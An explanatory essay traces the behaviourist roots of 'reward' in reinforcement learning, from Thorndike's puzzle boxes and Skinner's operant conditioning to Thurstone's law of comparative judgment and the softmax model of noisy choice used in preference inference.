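# The behaviourist lineage of reward in reinforcement learning, and the model of the person in preference inference

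## Reward, reinforcement and preference: what the words mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. The name and part of the idea come from the psychology of animal learning, where Edward Thorndike and later B. F. Skinner studied how the consequences of an animal's behaviour change what it does next. Much of the mathematics comes from optimal control, the engineering theory of how to steer a system well over time. More recently, researchers have also used reward to describe people.

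Researchers infer preferences in two main ways. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of someone's behaviour and infers a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number. Reward modelling fits a function to people's judgements, usually their choices between two outputs of a program, and then uses the function's scores to train the program.

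The term "reinforcement learning" itself has several meanings. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists use it for the way animals and people learn from rewards and punishments, computer scientists for a class of problems and algorithms, and neuroscientists for a particular brain network. The algorithms fit some human behaviour but fail to fit much of it, so a result about one of the three does not necessarily apply to the others.

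### The loop

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, illustrates the set-up with a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The part that makes the decisions is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state, here only whether the battery is high or low. It picks an action: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, if the battery is low, recharge. It then receives a reward signal, a single number, and enters a new state. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

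A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and rewards, where the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include any history that affects them. For example, if it mattered how often a robot's battery had run flat last week, the state would have to include that number.

The agent's task is to make the return as large as possible in expectation. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

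G_t = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + γ²R_(t+3) + …

R_(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, as in one of Sutton and Barto's exercises. The return at the start is then −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. The 6 is the largest reward, but it adds only 1.5 because it arrives two steps after the first. If γ were zero, the return would be just the first reward, −1.

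Since the agent cannot see the future, most algorithms estimate a value function: the return to expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state, if the agent keeps behaving in a certain way. A state's value can differ from the reward for leaving it, as in another of the textbook's examples. An agent wanders at random over a grid of 25 squares, with γ at 0.9. Leaving square A always gives a reward of +10, leaving square B always gives +5, and bumping into the edge gives −1. The value of A is only 8.8, because the move out of A puts the agent near the edge, where it will probably bump. The value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because the agent lands on a square with a positive value.

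In engineering, the designer chooses the rewards before learning starts. Sutton and Barto count the reward as part of the environment, even when it is computed inside the robot or animal. The reward defines the task, they argue, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. By contrast, a researcher who infers a reward function from a person's behaviour treats it as something that belongs to that person and explains what they do.

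### Five words that run together

In everyday speech a reward is something pleasant. People and animals often work for things because they enjoy them, but there is evidence that enjoying something and working for it can be separated. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in brain regions involved in reward. The rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths, they made the same facial expressions of liking as healthy rats.

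In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure, though the experiment directly shows only "wanting" without any pleasure the users could *report*. Not everyone accepts a deep split between wanting and pleasure. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that the same specification of a goal makes an animal work for it and produces the emotion when the goal arrives. Even on that theory, the work and the feeling are two effects, so a record of the work does not measure the feeling.

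A reinforcer is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. The definition doesn't depend on feelings or on what the event looks like. Skinner's test, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; published online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), is to count how often an animal does something, arrange for the event to follow it, and count again. If the frequency rises, the event is a reinforcer for that animal under those conditions. The event may add something, such as food, or remove something, such as a loud noise. Skinner thought that people guess what reinforces another creature from what reinforces them, which works only as far as the creature resembles them. He also thought that asking people can't replace the test, because a person may not know what reinforces her. The cocaine users seem to be an example of this.

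Skinner saw that defining a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour limits what the term can explain. If a pellet counts as a reinforcer because lever-pressing went up, saying that the pellet is reinforcing only restates the increase and doesn't explain it.

A reward signal is the number the agent receives at each time step. Sutton and Barto distinguish it from a reward in the ordinary sense, which is an object or event that an animal will approach and work for. They also distinguish it from a reinforcer, since a stimulus can strengthen a pattern of behaviour without being an evaluation of it. The designer fixes the reward signal in advance, so it can fail to produce the behaviour the designer wanted. In one of their exercises, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it doesn't improve. The likely reason is that escaping after ten steps earns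 the same total as escaping after ten thousand, so the signal doesn't reward a faster escape.

Researchers have not settled whether animals have anything like this number. Sutton and Barto think an animal's brain is unlikely to contain a single master reward signal, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the nature of an animal's reward function as an open question in the field.

Utility is a term from economics and decision theory for a number assigned to an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person ranks higher. Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians tied the word to pleasure, but in its modern technical sense the numbers only have to match the ranking, whatever the reasons for it. A person does not receive utility the way an agent receives a reward signal. The return in reinforcement learning is closer to utility than the reward signal is, because a utility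 usually scores a whole outcome and a reward signal scores a single step.

A preference is a comparison, such as preferring tea to coffee, and has no unit or size. The word can refer to what someone picks, what she says she would pick, or what she judges better on reflection. Economists who work with revealed preference infer preferences from what people pick. To turn comparisons into numbers, a researcher must also assume something about how closely a person's choices follow her preferences. The usual assumption is that people choose the option they prefer more often than the other, but not always.

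### Three claims called behaviourist

The concept of reward came partly from the study of conditioning, so both critics and admirers may call a method that uses it "behaviourist", a label that can mean quite different things.

Behaviourism can be a claim that only behaviour counts as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes a loose sense of the word, due to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in which a behaviourist is anyone who insists on testing hypotheses about the mind against behaviour. Few people would object to that. John Watson, who launched behaviourism as a programme in 1913, was stricter. He thought psychology should not study mental states at all, because they are private and science is public. A behaviourist may well record what people say about their own minds, since talk is behaviour too, but she treats it as something they do, with causes of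 its own, and does not simply take their word for it.

Behaviourism can also be the claim that past consequences explain behaviour. A rat presses the lever when the light is on because pressing under that light has brought food before. Skinner's school, radical behaviourism, made further assumptions. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, lists among them that organisms have no innate principles to guide their learning and that all learning happens through one general-purpose process. Reinforcement learning does not need these assumptions. Sutton and Barto deny that their approach implies a blank slate, and add that engineers have found it important to build knowledge in.

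Finally, it can be the claim that explanations of behaviour should not cite inner states as causes. Skinner accepted that thoughts and feelings exist, but he regarded them as more behaviour, occurring inside the body, and held that explaining what a man does by what he thinks leaves the thinking unexplained. His 1953 book, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's edition, gives the example of an author whose manuscripts are all rejected and who insists that he still "wants to write". Skinner was willing to agree, but he restated the want in terms of probability and reinforcement history: the man is very unlikely to write because his writing has gone unreinforced, but other conditions that would otherwise make him likely to write are still present.

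In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised a difficulty for paraphrases of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man who believes he has a dental appointment at two. Defining his belief as a tendency to turn up at two leaves out that he will turn up only if he also wants to keep the appointment, and "wants" is another mental word. The difficulty applies well beyond Skinner, since anyone who infers a desire from an action has to assume something about what the person believed.

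The three claims are independent. Edward Tolman and Clark Hull, both behaviourists by their own account, disagreed with much of what Skinner said about inner causes. Purely behavioural evidence can count in favour of an inner cause, as it does in an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981 and that Sutton and Barto describe. Rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a drug that made them sick, until those rats refused the pellets. When the experimenters returned the lever, now disconnected from the food, the rats that had been sick pressed it less than the others from the start, even though pressing had never led to sickness. Adams and Dickinson concluded that the rats had combined two pieces of knowledge, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

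Some psychologists explain the result without any such knowledge. In a follow-up by Adams, some rats had made 100 rewarded presses and others 500, and those that had made 500 kept pressing almost regardless of the sickness. So past consequences may explain an established habit better than they explain newer behaviour, and perhaps no single explanation holds even for one rat pressing one lever.

A researcher who uses IRL to infer preferences relies on behaviour as evidence, often as her only evidence. She doesn't need the claim about past consequences, because she can infer what someone wants without asking how he came to want it. She also disagrees with Skinner about inner causes, at least if she thinks the inferred reward function produces the behaviour and doesn't just summarise it. It would therefore be odd to call preference inference behaviourist without saying which of the claims it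 shares.

### An invented case

The following case is made up.

A woman walks home past a bakery on ten evenings and buys a pastry on seven of them. She says she wishes she had not. Then she starts taking a longer way home that does not pass the bakery.

What does she want?

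## From Thorndike's law of effect to Skinner's operant conditioning, 1898 to 1974

### The puzzle boxes

In the late 1890s Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and timed how long they took to get out. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) reprints the study, which was his 1898 doctoral dissertation. The cat could open the door of each box with a simple act. In box A it had to pull a wire loop hanging six inches above the floor. Other boxes had a wooden button to turn, a lever to press or a latch to lift. There was food outside, but most cats paid it little attention at first. They clawed, bit and squeezed at everything in reach, for eight or ten minutes if necessary, until they opened the door by accident.

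Cat 12 took 160 seconds to escape from box A the first time. Its next four times were 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and its 24th was 7 seconds. Thorndike thought this gradual, uneven decline counted against the idea that cats reason their way out, because a cat that understood that the loop opened the box should have gone straight to it from then on.

Five of the eight cats that tried the box with a thumb latch never learned to escape, and neither did four of the five that had to claw down a loop hanging outside the bars. Box Z had no mechanism, and Thorndike opened the door for some cats whenever they licked themselves and for others whenever they scratched. The cats learned to do this, but the lick soon shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out. If Thorndike didn't open the door after one of these feeble licks, the cat didn't immediately repeat it, though it would have tried a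 latch again. He admitted that he couldn't explain why the lick shrank or why the cat didn't repeat it.

In Thorndike's 1898 text, the successful act is "stamped in by the resulting pleasure". By 1911 he had turned this into the law of effect. Under this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

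Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, traces the law to the Victorian writers Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, who held that pleasure fixes a successful movement and pain blocks a harmful one. Thorndike instead defined his terms by the animal's behaviour. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach and keep, while a discomforting state is one that it commonly avoids and abandons. An observer can apply both definitions by watching the animal, without knowing whether it feels anything.

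For Thorndike, something could be satisfying without being good for the animal. His examples of powerful human satisfiers include overeating and alcoholic intoxication. He thought that only observation could settle what satisfies a given animal, but he provisionally guessed that the mechanism was nerve cells keeping the connections that favour their own life processes.

Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, points out that for Thorndike, satisfaction strengthened the bond between a situation and a response but was not itself part of what the animal learned. On this account, a trained cat in box A comes to feel like clawing at the loop, as Hearst loosely puts it, without expecting freedom or food. Later experiments on rats tested this idea.

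### "Right" and "wrong"

Around 1930 Thorndike returned to the study of learning, now mostly with people, and changed his mind about two things.

Thorndike had believed that repetition alone strengthens a response somewhat, a principle he called the law of exercise. To test it, he asked blindfolded people to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how they were doing. The lengths they drew most often at the start did not become more frequent, and the drawings did not generally become more uniform. When he told people the length of each line, they improved. He concluded that repetition matters mainly because it gives consequences an opportunity to affect the response.

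Thorndike also changed his mind about punishment. In a typical experiment, he read a person a long list of words, the person answered each with a number or another word, and he announced "right" or "wrong". People tended to repeat the answers he had called right, but seemed no less likely to repeat the ones he had called wrong. An experiment with chicks gave a similar result. One of three alleys led to a minute in a large compartment with grain and other chicks, and the other two led to half a minute of confinement. The reward strengthened the choice of alley that led to it, while confinement had little effect on later choices. Thorndike withdrew the second half of his law. He now thought that punishment works indirectly, if at all, by making behaviour more varied until some action is rewarded.

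The evidence for this was weaker than it looked. If there were five possible answers, Thorndike assumed that a person would repeat each one 20 per cent of the time by chance. But people have favourite answers. Suppose someone would repeat an answer 40 per cent of the time if nobody commented, and "wrong" cuts this to 25 per cent. Measured against 20 per cent, the punishment seems to have made the answer more likely. Postman reports that experimenters who measured how often people repeated answers without comment found that "wrong" weakened answers about as much as "right" strengthened them. Thorndike's group, however, failed to find this weakening even after allowing for favourite answers.

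The chick data had a different flaw. After being confined, the chicks were often reluctant to enter any alley, and the experimenters left those trials out of the count. Hearst notes that omitting them would hide some of the effect of punishment.

It is also unclear whether "right" and "wrong" acted as reward and punishment or only as information. A person who hears "right" learns which answer to give next time, while "wrong" rules out only one of several answers. Postman doubted that "wrong" was a punishment at all when the answers were arbitrary, since a person may take it as a signal to guess again. If so, the experiments compared more information with less, and are weak evidence about punishment in general. Skinner at first reached a conclusion like Thorndike's from his own work with animals. He later accepted that sufficiently severe punishment can weaken behaviour quite effectively,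 but he still advised against it because of its emotional and social effects.

### Hull's needs and drives

In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull proposed that all reinforcers reduce a biological need. An animal has a need when it lacks something necessary for survival, such as food or water, or when a condition such as its temperature is too far from the best level. The need produces a drive, an internal state that pushes the animal into activity. If the animal responds to a stimulus at about the time the signals of the need diminish, the stimulus becomes more likely to produce that response again. Because people and animals also learn many things without receiving food or water, Hull added secondary reinforcement, in which a stimulus that regularly accompanies the reduction of a need becomes a reinforcer itself.

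Hull's theory, which attributes all reinforcement to need reduction, was attractive because an experimenter could, in principle, identify a reinforcer before seeing whether it reinforced anything. In practice this was difficult even for hunger. Meehl, in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950; online 2019), observed that the evidence on the physiological basis of hunger was very incomplete, and that there was practically no information about why turning off a light, or the company of another animal, should reinforce behaviour. In the same year Sheffield and Roby showed that hungry rats would learn in order to get saccharin, which is sweet but has no food value. A defender of Hull could reply that sweetness had become a secondary reinforcer through its past association with milk. But the rats kept working for saccharin even though it never relieved their hunger, which is hard to reconcile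 with Hull's theory.

### The operant

B. F. Skinner explained behaviour without appealing to satisfaction or needs. His first book, *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), barely mentioned Thorndike. Hearst reports that after a reviewer complained about this, Skinner wrote to Thorndike that it had "always been obvious that I was merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments".

Thorndike put a cat in a box, timed its escape and put it back for another trial. Skinner's important change was to leave a rat in a chamber with a lever it could press whenever it liked, and to measure its rate of pressing instead of the time taken on a trial. Food arrived after some of the presses.

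An operant is a class of behaviour that the experimenter defines by its effect on the environment. Any movement that pushes the lever down counts as a lever press, whether the rat uses either paw or its nose. Skinner contrasted operants with reflexes of the kind Ivan Pavlov had studied, in which a stimulus such as food in the mouth makes a dog salivate. No stimulus makes a rat press a lever in that way. A light can become a signal that pressing will now be rewarded, but the rat may see the light and do something else.

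Skinner defined a reinforcer as whatever makes the operant it follows more frequent. But an experimenter can't reinforce lever-pressing in an animal that never presses the lever. Skinner's solution was shaping, which can produce behaviour that might otherwise never occur. *Science and Human Behavior* describes how to get a pigeon to peck a particular spot on the wall. The experimenter first gives the bird food for turning slightly towards the spot. Once it does this often, she feeds it only for moving towards the spot, then only for moving its head towards the wall, and finally only for pecking the spot. Each requirement is only a little beyond what the bird already does, so she never has to wait long.

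The experimenter must also decide how often to reinforce. Charles Ferster and Skinner catalogued the effects of different schedules in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). Under a fixed-ratio schedule, food follows a set number of responses, such as fifty. A pigeon typically pauses after eating, then responds rapidly until the next delivery. If the required number varies unpredictably around an average, it responds fast with little pausing. Under a fixed-interval schedule, food follows the first response after a set time, such as a minute. The pigeon responds little just after eating, then faster and faster as the minute runs out. If the interval varies, it responds at a moderate, steady rate. Behaviour that was reinforced only some of the time also tends to last longer once the food stops than behaviour that was reinforced every time.

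These patterns appeared in several species, which is probably the best evidence for Skinner's approach. They also show how strongly behaviour depends on the rule for delivering food. Two pigeons can earn the same amount of food per hour and behave quite differently, because one's food depends on how much it pecks and the other's depends mostly on how much time has passed.

### Purpose and private events

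Such behaviour looks purposeful, as if the rat presses in order to get food. Skinner agreed that this needed explaining, but a future pellet can't cause a present press. He explained the press by past consequences instead: the rat presses because similar presses have brought food before.

Skinner treated human purposes in the same way. In *Science and Human Behavior*, he considers a man who says he is looking for his glasses. Skinner thought this amounts to several statements about behaviour and its history: the man has lost his glasses, he will stop what he is doing when he finds them, and doing this sort of thing has led him to his glasses in the past. This paraphrase works fairly well for the glasses. It is less clear how to paraphrase a purpose that nobody has ever achieved, such as proving a new theorem. Skinner could appeal to the man's success with other theorems, but he would then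 have to say which past acts count as similar, and the most natural way to group them is by what the man was trying to do.

Skinner accepted that people have inner lives, although he is often believed to have denied it. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* (2023), he rejects the doctrine that psychology must confine itself to public events, and remarks that it "was never good behaviorism". In another extract, in the Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 8*, he insists that a science of behaviour must deal with what happens inside the body, and writes that the skin "is not that important as a boundary". He did deny that a toothache or a thought has some special non-physical nature.

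Skinner also explained how people learn to describe private events. A parent cannot feel a child's pain, so she teaches the word "hurts" when she sees a scraped knee or hears crying. The child then applies the word to a sensation that nobody else can check. Skinner thought our vocabulary for inner states is so imprecise because the people who taught it to us could observe only the public signs. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, he recalls disagreeing with Watson on this subject. Watson thought that introspection yields the wrong kind of data, whereas Skinner thought the difference lay in how private events come to control what a person says.

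Thorndike had already moved toward this view. He imagined twenty scientists trying to measure the toothache of John Smith, who is one of the twenty. John has an extra source of information, the nerves in his own teeth, but he still has to compare his pain with a scale, and well-trained observers might do this more accurately. Neither Thorndike nor Skinner ignored what people say about themselves, but both thought that a person could be wrong about it.

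### Is the law of effect circular?

If a reinforcer is defined as whatever strengthens behaviour, saying that behaviour became stronger because it was reinforced seems to explain nothing. Postman raised a version of this objection against Thorndike. Thorndike's satisfiers could be identified independently of their strengthening effect, because an animal seeks them out, but his laboratory never checked for this separately. The experimenters assumed that hearing "right" was satisfying.

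Meehl replied with a story about a Martian who knows nothing about hunger or pleasure and is watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but later it almost always turns right. The Martian notes that a right turn brings the rat closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, and puts it in front of a cup of sunflower seeds, among other things. He varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. So far he has learned that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze when the rat has not eaten recently, a claim that could easily have been false.

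He then tries the seeds on other behaviour, such as pulling chains, pressing levers and rolling marbles, and finds that they strengthen all of it. Other reinforcers give the same result. Meehl calls such reinforcers trans-situational. His Weak Law of Effect is the generalisation that all reinforcers are trans-situational, meaning that if something strengthens one response an animal can learn, it will strengthen the others. The Strong Law of Effect adds that no learning happens without such a reinforcer. Both laws are empirical claims. Someone who says that a rat learned to roll a marble because it got sunflower seeds is relying on what seeds have done elsewhere, much as someone might say that a door keeps closing because it has a spring.

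This answers the charge of circularity, provided the psychologist has tested the reinforcer elsewhere. Meehl left open whether the Weak Law is true, though he noted that it would be next to impossible to use food to train a very hungry cat to carry a piece of liver across a room. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner's who trained animals commercially, reported in 1961 that a raccoon that was supposed to drop coins into a box for food began rubbing the coins together instead and would not let go of them. In 1975 Sara Shettleworth found that food readily increased digging and rearing up in hamsters but had little effect on face-washing. Thorndike's licking cats may have been an early example. So a reinforcer usually works on many kinds of behaviour, but an experimenter can't assume it will work on all of them.

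David Premack questioned whether reinforcers are a special class of things. From 1959 onwards, he argued that the opportunity to do one activity reinforces any other activity that the individual does less of when free to choose. When he gave schoolchildren free access to a pinball machine and a sweet dispenser, some mostly played and others mostly ate. He then made one activity depend on the other. The children who preferred pinball ate more sweets if eating earned them a turn at the machine, but they did not play more to earn sweets. The reverse was true of the children who preferred eating. He later reversed the relation within the same rats. When they were short of water, they ran in a wheel to get a drink, and when they had plenty of water but little access to the wheel, they drank to get a chance to run.

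Premack's account avoids circularity because the experimenter measures how much of each activity an individual does freely, and predicts from that what will reinforce what. In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison showed that the rule needed correcting. Suppose that a child left to herself reads for 20 minutes in an evening and draws for 10. According to Premack, drawing should not reinforce reading, since she does less of it. But suppose she must now read for 30 minutes to earn 5 minutes of drawing. If she goes on reading for 20 minutes, she will get only about 3 minutes of drawing. Timberlake and Allison predicted that she would read more. In their rule, an activity will act as a reinforcer when

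I / C > O_i / O_c

I is the amount of the first activity that the schedule demands, C is the amount of the second that it then allows, and O_i and O_c are the amounts of each that the individual does freely. Here I/C is 30/5, or 6, and O_i/O_c is 20/10, or 2, so drawing should reinforce reading. In this account, the child has a usual balance of activities and partly restores it when somebody upsets it, rather than wanting as much drawing as possible.

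### What the rats had learned

If Thorndike was right about the bond between situation and response, a rat that finds no reward in a maze should learn little about it. Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 by running hungry rats through a maze with six choice points once a day. One group found food at the end every day. A second group was fed later and elsewhere for the first six days, then found food in the maze from the seventh day on. A third found food from the third day on. The rats in the second and third groups improved only slightly before they found food. But the day after they first found it, their errors fell abruptly, nearly to the level of the rats that had found food all along. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik got the same result in 1930 with a longer maze and food from the eleventh day.

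Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout of the maze all along but had had no reason to use what they knew. Psychologists call this latent learning. A defender of the Strong Law could say that the end of the maze was weakly reinforcing even without food, since the experimenter took the rat out and returned it to its cage. That may explain the slight early improvement, but not why a single meal had so large an effect when the rats rewarded from the start had needed several. Hull came to believe that the size of a reward affects how vigorously an animal performs rather than how strong its habit is. This makes the result easier to explain but gives up Thorndike's claim that a bigger reward makes a stronger bond.

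Latent learning suggests that animals can learn without reward, and outcome devaluation suggests that the reward can be part of what they learn. Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for pellets, then paired the pellets with sickness. The rats later pressed less, even in a test where pressing produced no pellets. Adams and Dickinson used two kinds of food in their 1981 study to rule out the possibility that sickness simply makes rats less active or less keen on food in general. The rats earned one kind by pressing and received the other for free. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

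On Thorndike's theory this should not happen. The pellets had strengthened the bond during training but were not part of it, and nothing had happened at the lever since to weaken it. The rats must have remembered that pressing produced pellets. But Adams's heavily trained rats kept pressing regardless, as Thorndike would have predicted, so a bond may be a fair description of a well-practised habit. Nobody knows how far this extends to people. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried five times to produce such habits in human volunteers by overtraining them, and had failed each time.

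### Language, awareness and instructions

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner extended his account to speech, arguing that people talk as they do because of how listeners have responded to them. The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959 and argued that its technical terms lose their meaning outside the laboratory. In a Skinner box, the experimenter knows which light is the stimulus. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the person could just as well have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, and we would then cite other properties, so we can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response.

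Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement. Skinner allowed that a writer may be reinforced by the thought of people reading his work long after his death. Chomsky argued that when the term is used this broadly, "Y reinforces X" only means that X wants Y, likes Y or wishes that Y were so, and is less precise than those ordinary words.

The behaviourist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied to Chomsky in 1970. He pointed out that some of what Chomsky attacked was not Skinner's view, including the idea that reinforcers work by reducing drives. He also argued that *Verbal Behavior* offered a hypothesis, not findings, that speech obeys the same laws as other operants. In his view, being unable to name the stimulus for a remark about a painting no more refutes this hypothesis than being unable to predict the path of a falling leaf refutes physics.

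MacCorquodale was right about the drives, but his defence also concedes a good deal. Meehl's answer to the circularity charge depends on having tested a reinforcer in another setting, just as physicists have tested their laws on many simpler objects. Nobody had done this for most of the reinforcers that Skinner used to explain conversation. Without such tests, Chomsky's objection stands even if speech turns out to be operant behaviour.

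The laboratory evidence on people was less secure than the evidence on rats. Thorndike had thought that rewards work on people automatically, without their noticing. In one of his experiments, people chose which of two Christmas cards they liked better, and whenever they chose a card with gold on it, the experimenter said he liked that one too. Many came to choose the gold cards consistently. In 1955 Joel Greenspoon asked people to say any words that came to mind, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after plural nouns. They said more plural nouns, and hardly any could say why.

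William Brewer reviewed experiments like these in 1974, in a chapter called "There Is No Convincing Evidence for Operant or Classical Conditioning in Adult Humans". He argued that people's behaviour changes in them because they work out what is going on. When experimenters questioned people more carefully after studies like Greenspoon's, the ones whose behaviour had changed often had a theory about what the experimenter wanted. The theory might be slightly wrong, for example that they should keep naming things of the same kind, but following it would still produce plural nouns.

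Other experiments showed this more directly. After a tone has preceded an electric shock several times, people begin to sweat when they hear the tone. If the experimenter then tells them there will be no more shocks, the sweating immediately drops sharply. A mechanical bond should fade only gradually, as the tone keeps occurring without the shock.

Some evidence suggests that consequences can act on adults without their knowledge. In 1959 Ralph Hefferline and colleagues arranged for a tiny thumb twitch to switch off an unpleasant noise. The twitches became more frequent, although participants did not know they were doing anything. But Hearst, writing 25 years after Brewer, notes that researchers still seriously question learning without awareness in many of the situations that Thorndike devised. If Brewer is broadly right, a consequence often changes what a person does through what she thinks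 it means.

Instructions can even override a schedule. In a 1966 study, Kaufman, Baron and Kopp put everyone on the same schedule, in which money became available at unpredictable intervals, but described it differently to different people. Those who believed that payment depended on the number of responses worked very fast, while those who believed that it came at fixed times responded much more slowly. In 1979, Mark Galizio found that volunteers kept following false instructions as long as doing so cost them nothing, but most stopped once it lost them money.

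Skinner's theory already allowed for such results. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner (1969) distinguishes behaviour shaped directly by its consequences from behaviour that follows a rule, by which he meant a description of what leads to what, such as advice, a law or a recipe. He compares a baseball player moving under a ball to catch it with a ship's commander trying to get beneath a returning satellite. The player has learned from catching many balls, while the commander, who may never have recovered a satellite, follows calculations. Skinner thought people obey rules because doing so has brought good results in the past.

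Galizio's result fits this well, since his volunteers gave up rules once following them left them worse off. But Skinner's distinction also makes his account harder to test. A person has to understand a rule to follow it, even if she has never heard its words in that order before, and schedules of reinforcement don't explain how she does that. Two people with the same history of rewards in a task may also behave differently because somebody told them different things about it. An observer who sees only the rewards and the behaviour will then misread at least one of them.

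### What the tradition assumed about people

Thorndike and Skinner assumed that much the same process changes behaviour in animals and people, and that what someone does now depends largely on the consequences of her past actions. They did not assume that she maximises anything. Under the law of effect, satisfaction strengthens the act it follows, whether or not a better act was available. A pigeon on a fixed-interval schedule pecks many times before the interval is up, although a single well-timed peck would bring the same food. Thorndike thought a cat would almost certainly never learn to escape promptly if the door opened 500 seconds after it turned the button, however much it wanted to get out.

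Theorists can redescribe such animals as maximisers with a strong dislike of waiting and a poor sense of time. Researchers disputed whether animals come close to maximising after Richard Herrnstein discovered the matching law, a regularity in how animals divide their responses between two sources of food. But a preference for the largest total reward is a theorist's addition to the law of effect. Thorndike himself said that people pick up bad habits because their nerve cells choose their immediate advantage.

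Skinner explains self-control without placing a person's options on a single scale of value. In *Science and Human Behavior* he says that people control themselves when the same act has both good and bad consequences, and that they do it by changing their surroundings to make the act less likely. A simple case would be a woman who buys pastries, regrets it, and then takes a longer way home. The taste reinforces buying the pastries, and taking the longer way is reinforced because it prevents the unpleasant regret. Skinner would need evidence about her past to show that this explanation is right.

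## Where the noisy chooser came from, 1927 to 1974

Unlike Skinner, researchers who infer what people want from what they do usually assume that a person's options all have places on one scale of value. In the usual formula, she chooses option i with probability

P(i) = exp(βV_i) / Σ_j exp(βV_j)

V_i is the value of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. The inverse temperature, β, sets how closely her choices follow the values. If β is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the option with the highest value. Researchers call the formula the softmax rule and the person it describes noisily rational.

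The formula came from the measurement of sensation, with almost no influence from the law of effect. Economists later gave it a quite different justification.

### Thurstone's inconsistent judge

In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference between two weights that a person can notice is roughly a fixed fraction of the weight. Gustav Fechner concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure things that have no physical magnitude, such as the excellence of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed measuring them using the inconsistency of people's judgements. Somebody who compares the same two specimens repeatedly will not always prefer the same one, and the closer the specimens are in quality, the more evenly her judgements will divide.

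Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces some reaction in the judge, which varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. She prefers specimen 1 whenever her reaction to it is the higher of the two. If the reactions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the distance between the specimens on the scale is

S_1 − S_2 = x_12 √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2)

S_1 and S_2 are the positions of the two specimens, σ_1 and σ_2 are the spreads of the reactions to them, and r is the correlation between the two reactions. The researcher gets x_12 from the judgements by taking the proportion of comparisons that specimen 1 wins and finding the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

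In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero. Measured in units of the spread, the distance between the specimens is 1.414 times x_12. If specimen 1 wins 76 per cent of the time, x_12 is about 0.71 and the specimens are one unit apart. If they were two units apart, specimen 1 would win about 92 per cent of the time.

The noise is therefore a fluctuation inside the judge, but Thurstone made no claim about what fluctuates. He left his readers free to think of it as mental, neural, chemical or electrical. He also called the scale an artificial construct and said we have no idea what its physical reality might be, if it has any. He did not count the normal curve for a single judge as an assumption, because he spaced the scale to produce it. This definition of the scale could still fail a test, since a spacing that makes the judge's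 reactions to one specimen normal might not make the reactions to neighbouring specimens normal.

Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that without a physical magnitude to check against, no judgement is objectively correct, so the noise is not a departure from a right answer. The proportions only record how often judgements agree. Later users of the softmax rule often add to Thurstone's theory by describing the less common choice as a mistake.

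Thurstone extended the law from one judge who makes many comparisons to a group whose members each compare every pair once. He recognised that this needed a further assumption, because if 76 per cent of a group prefer specimen 1, each member may be undecided, or three quarters of them may firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other. He thought the method was safe unless prejudices for or against some feature split the group.

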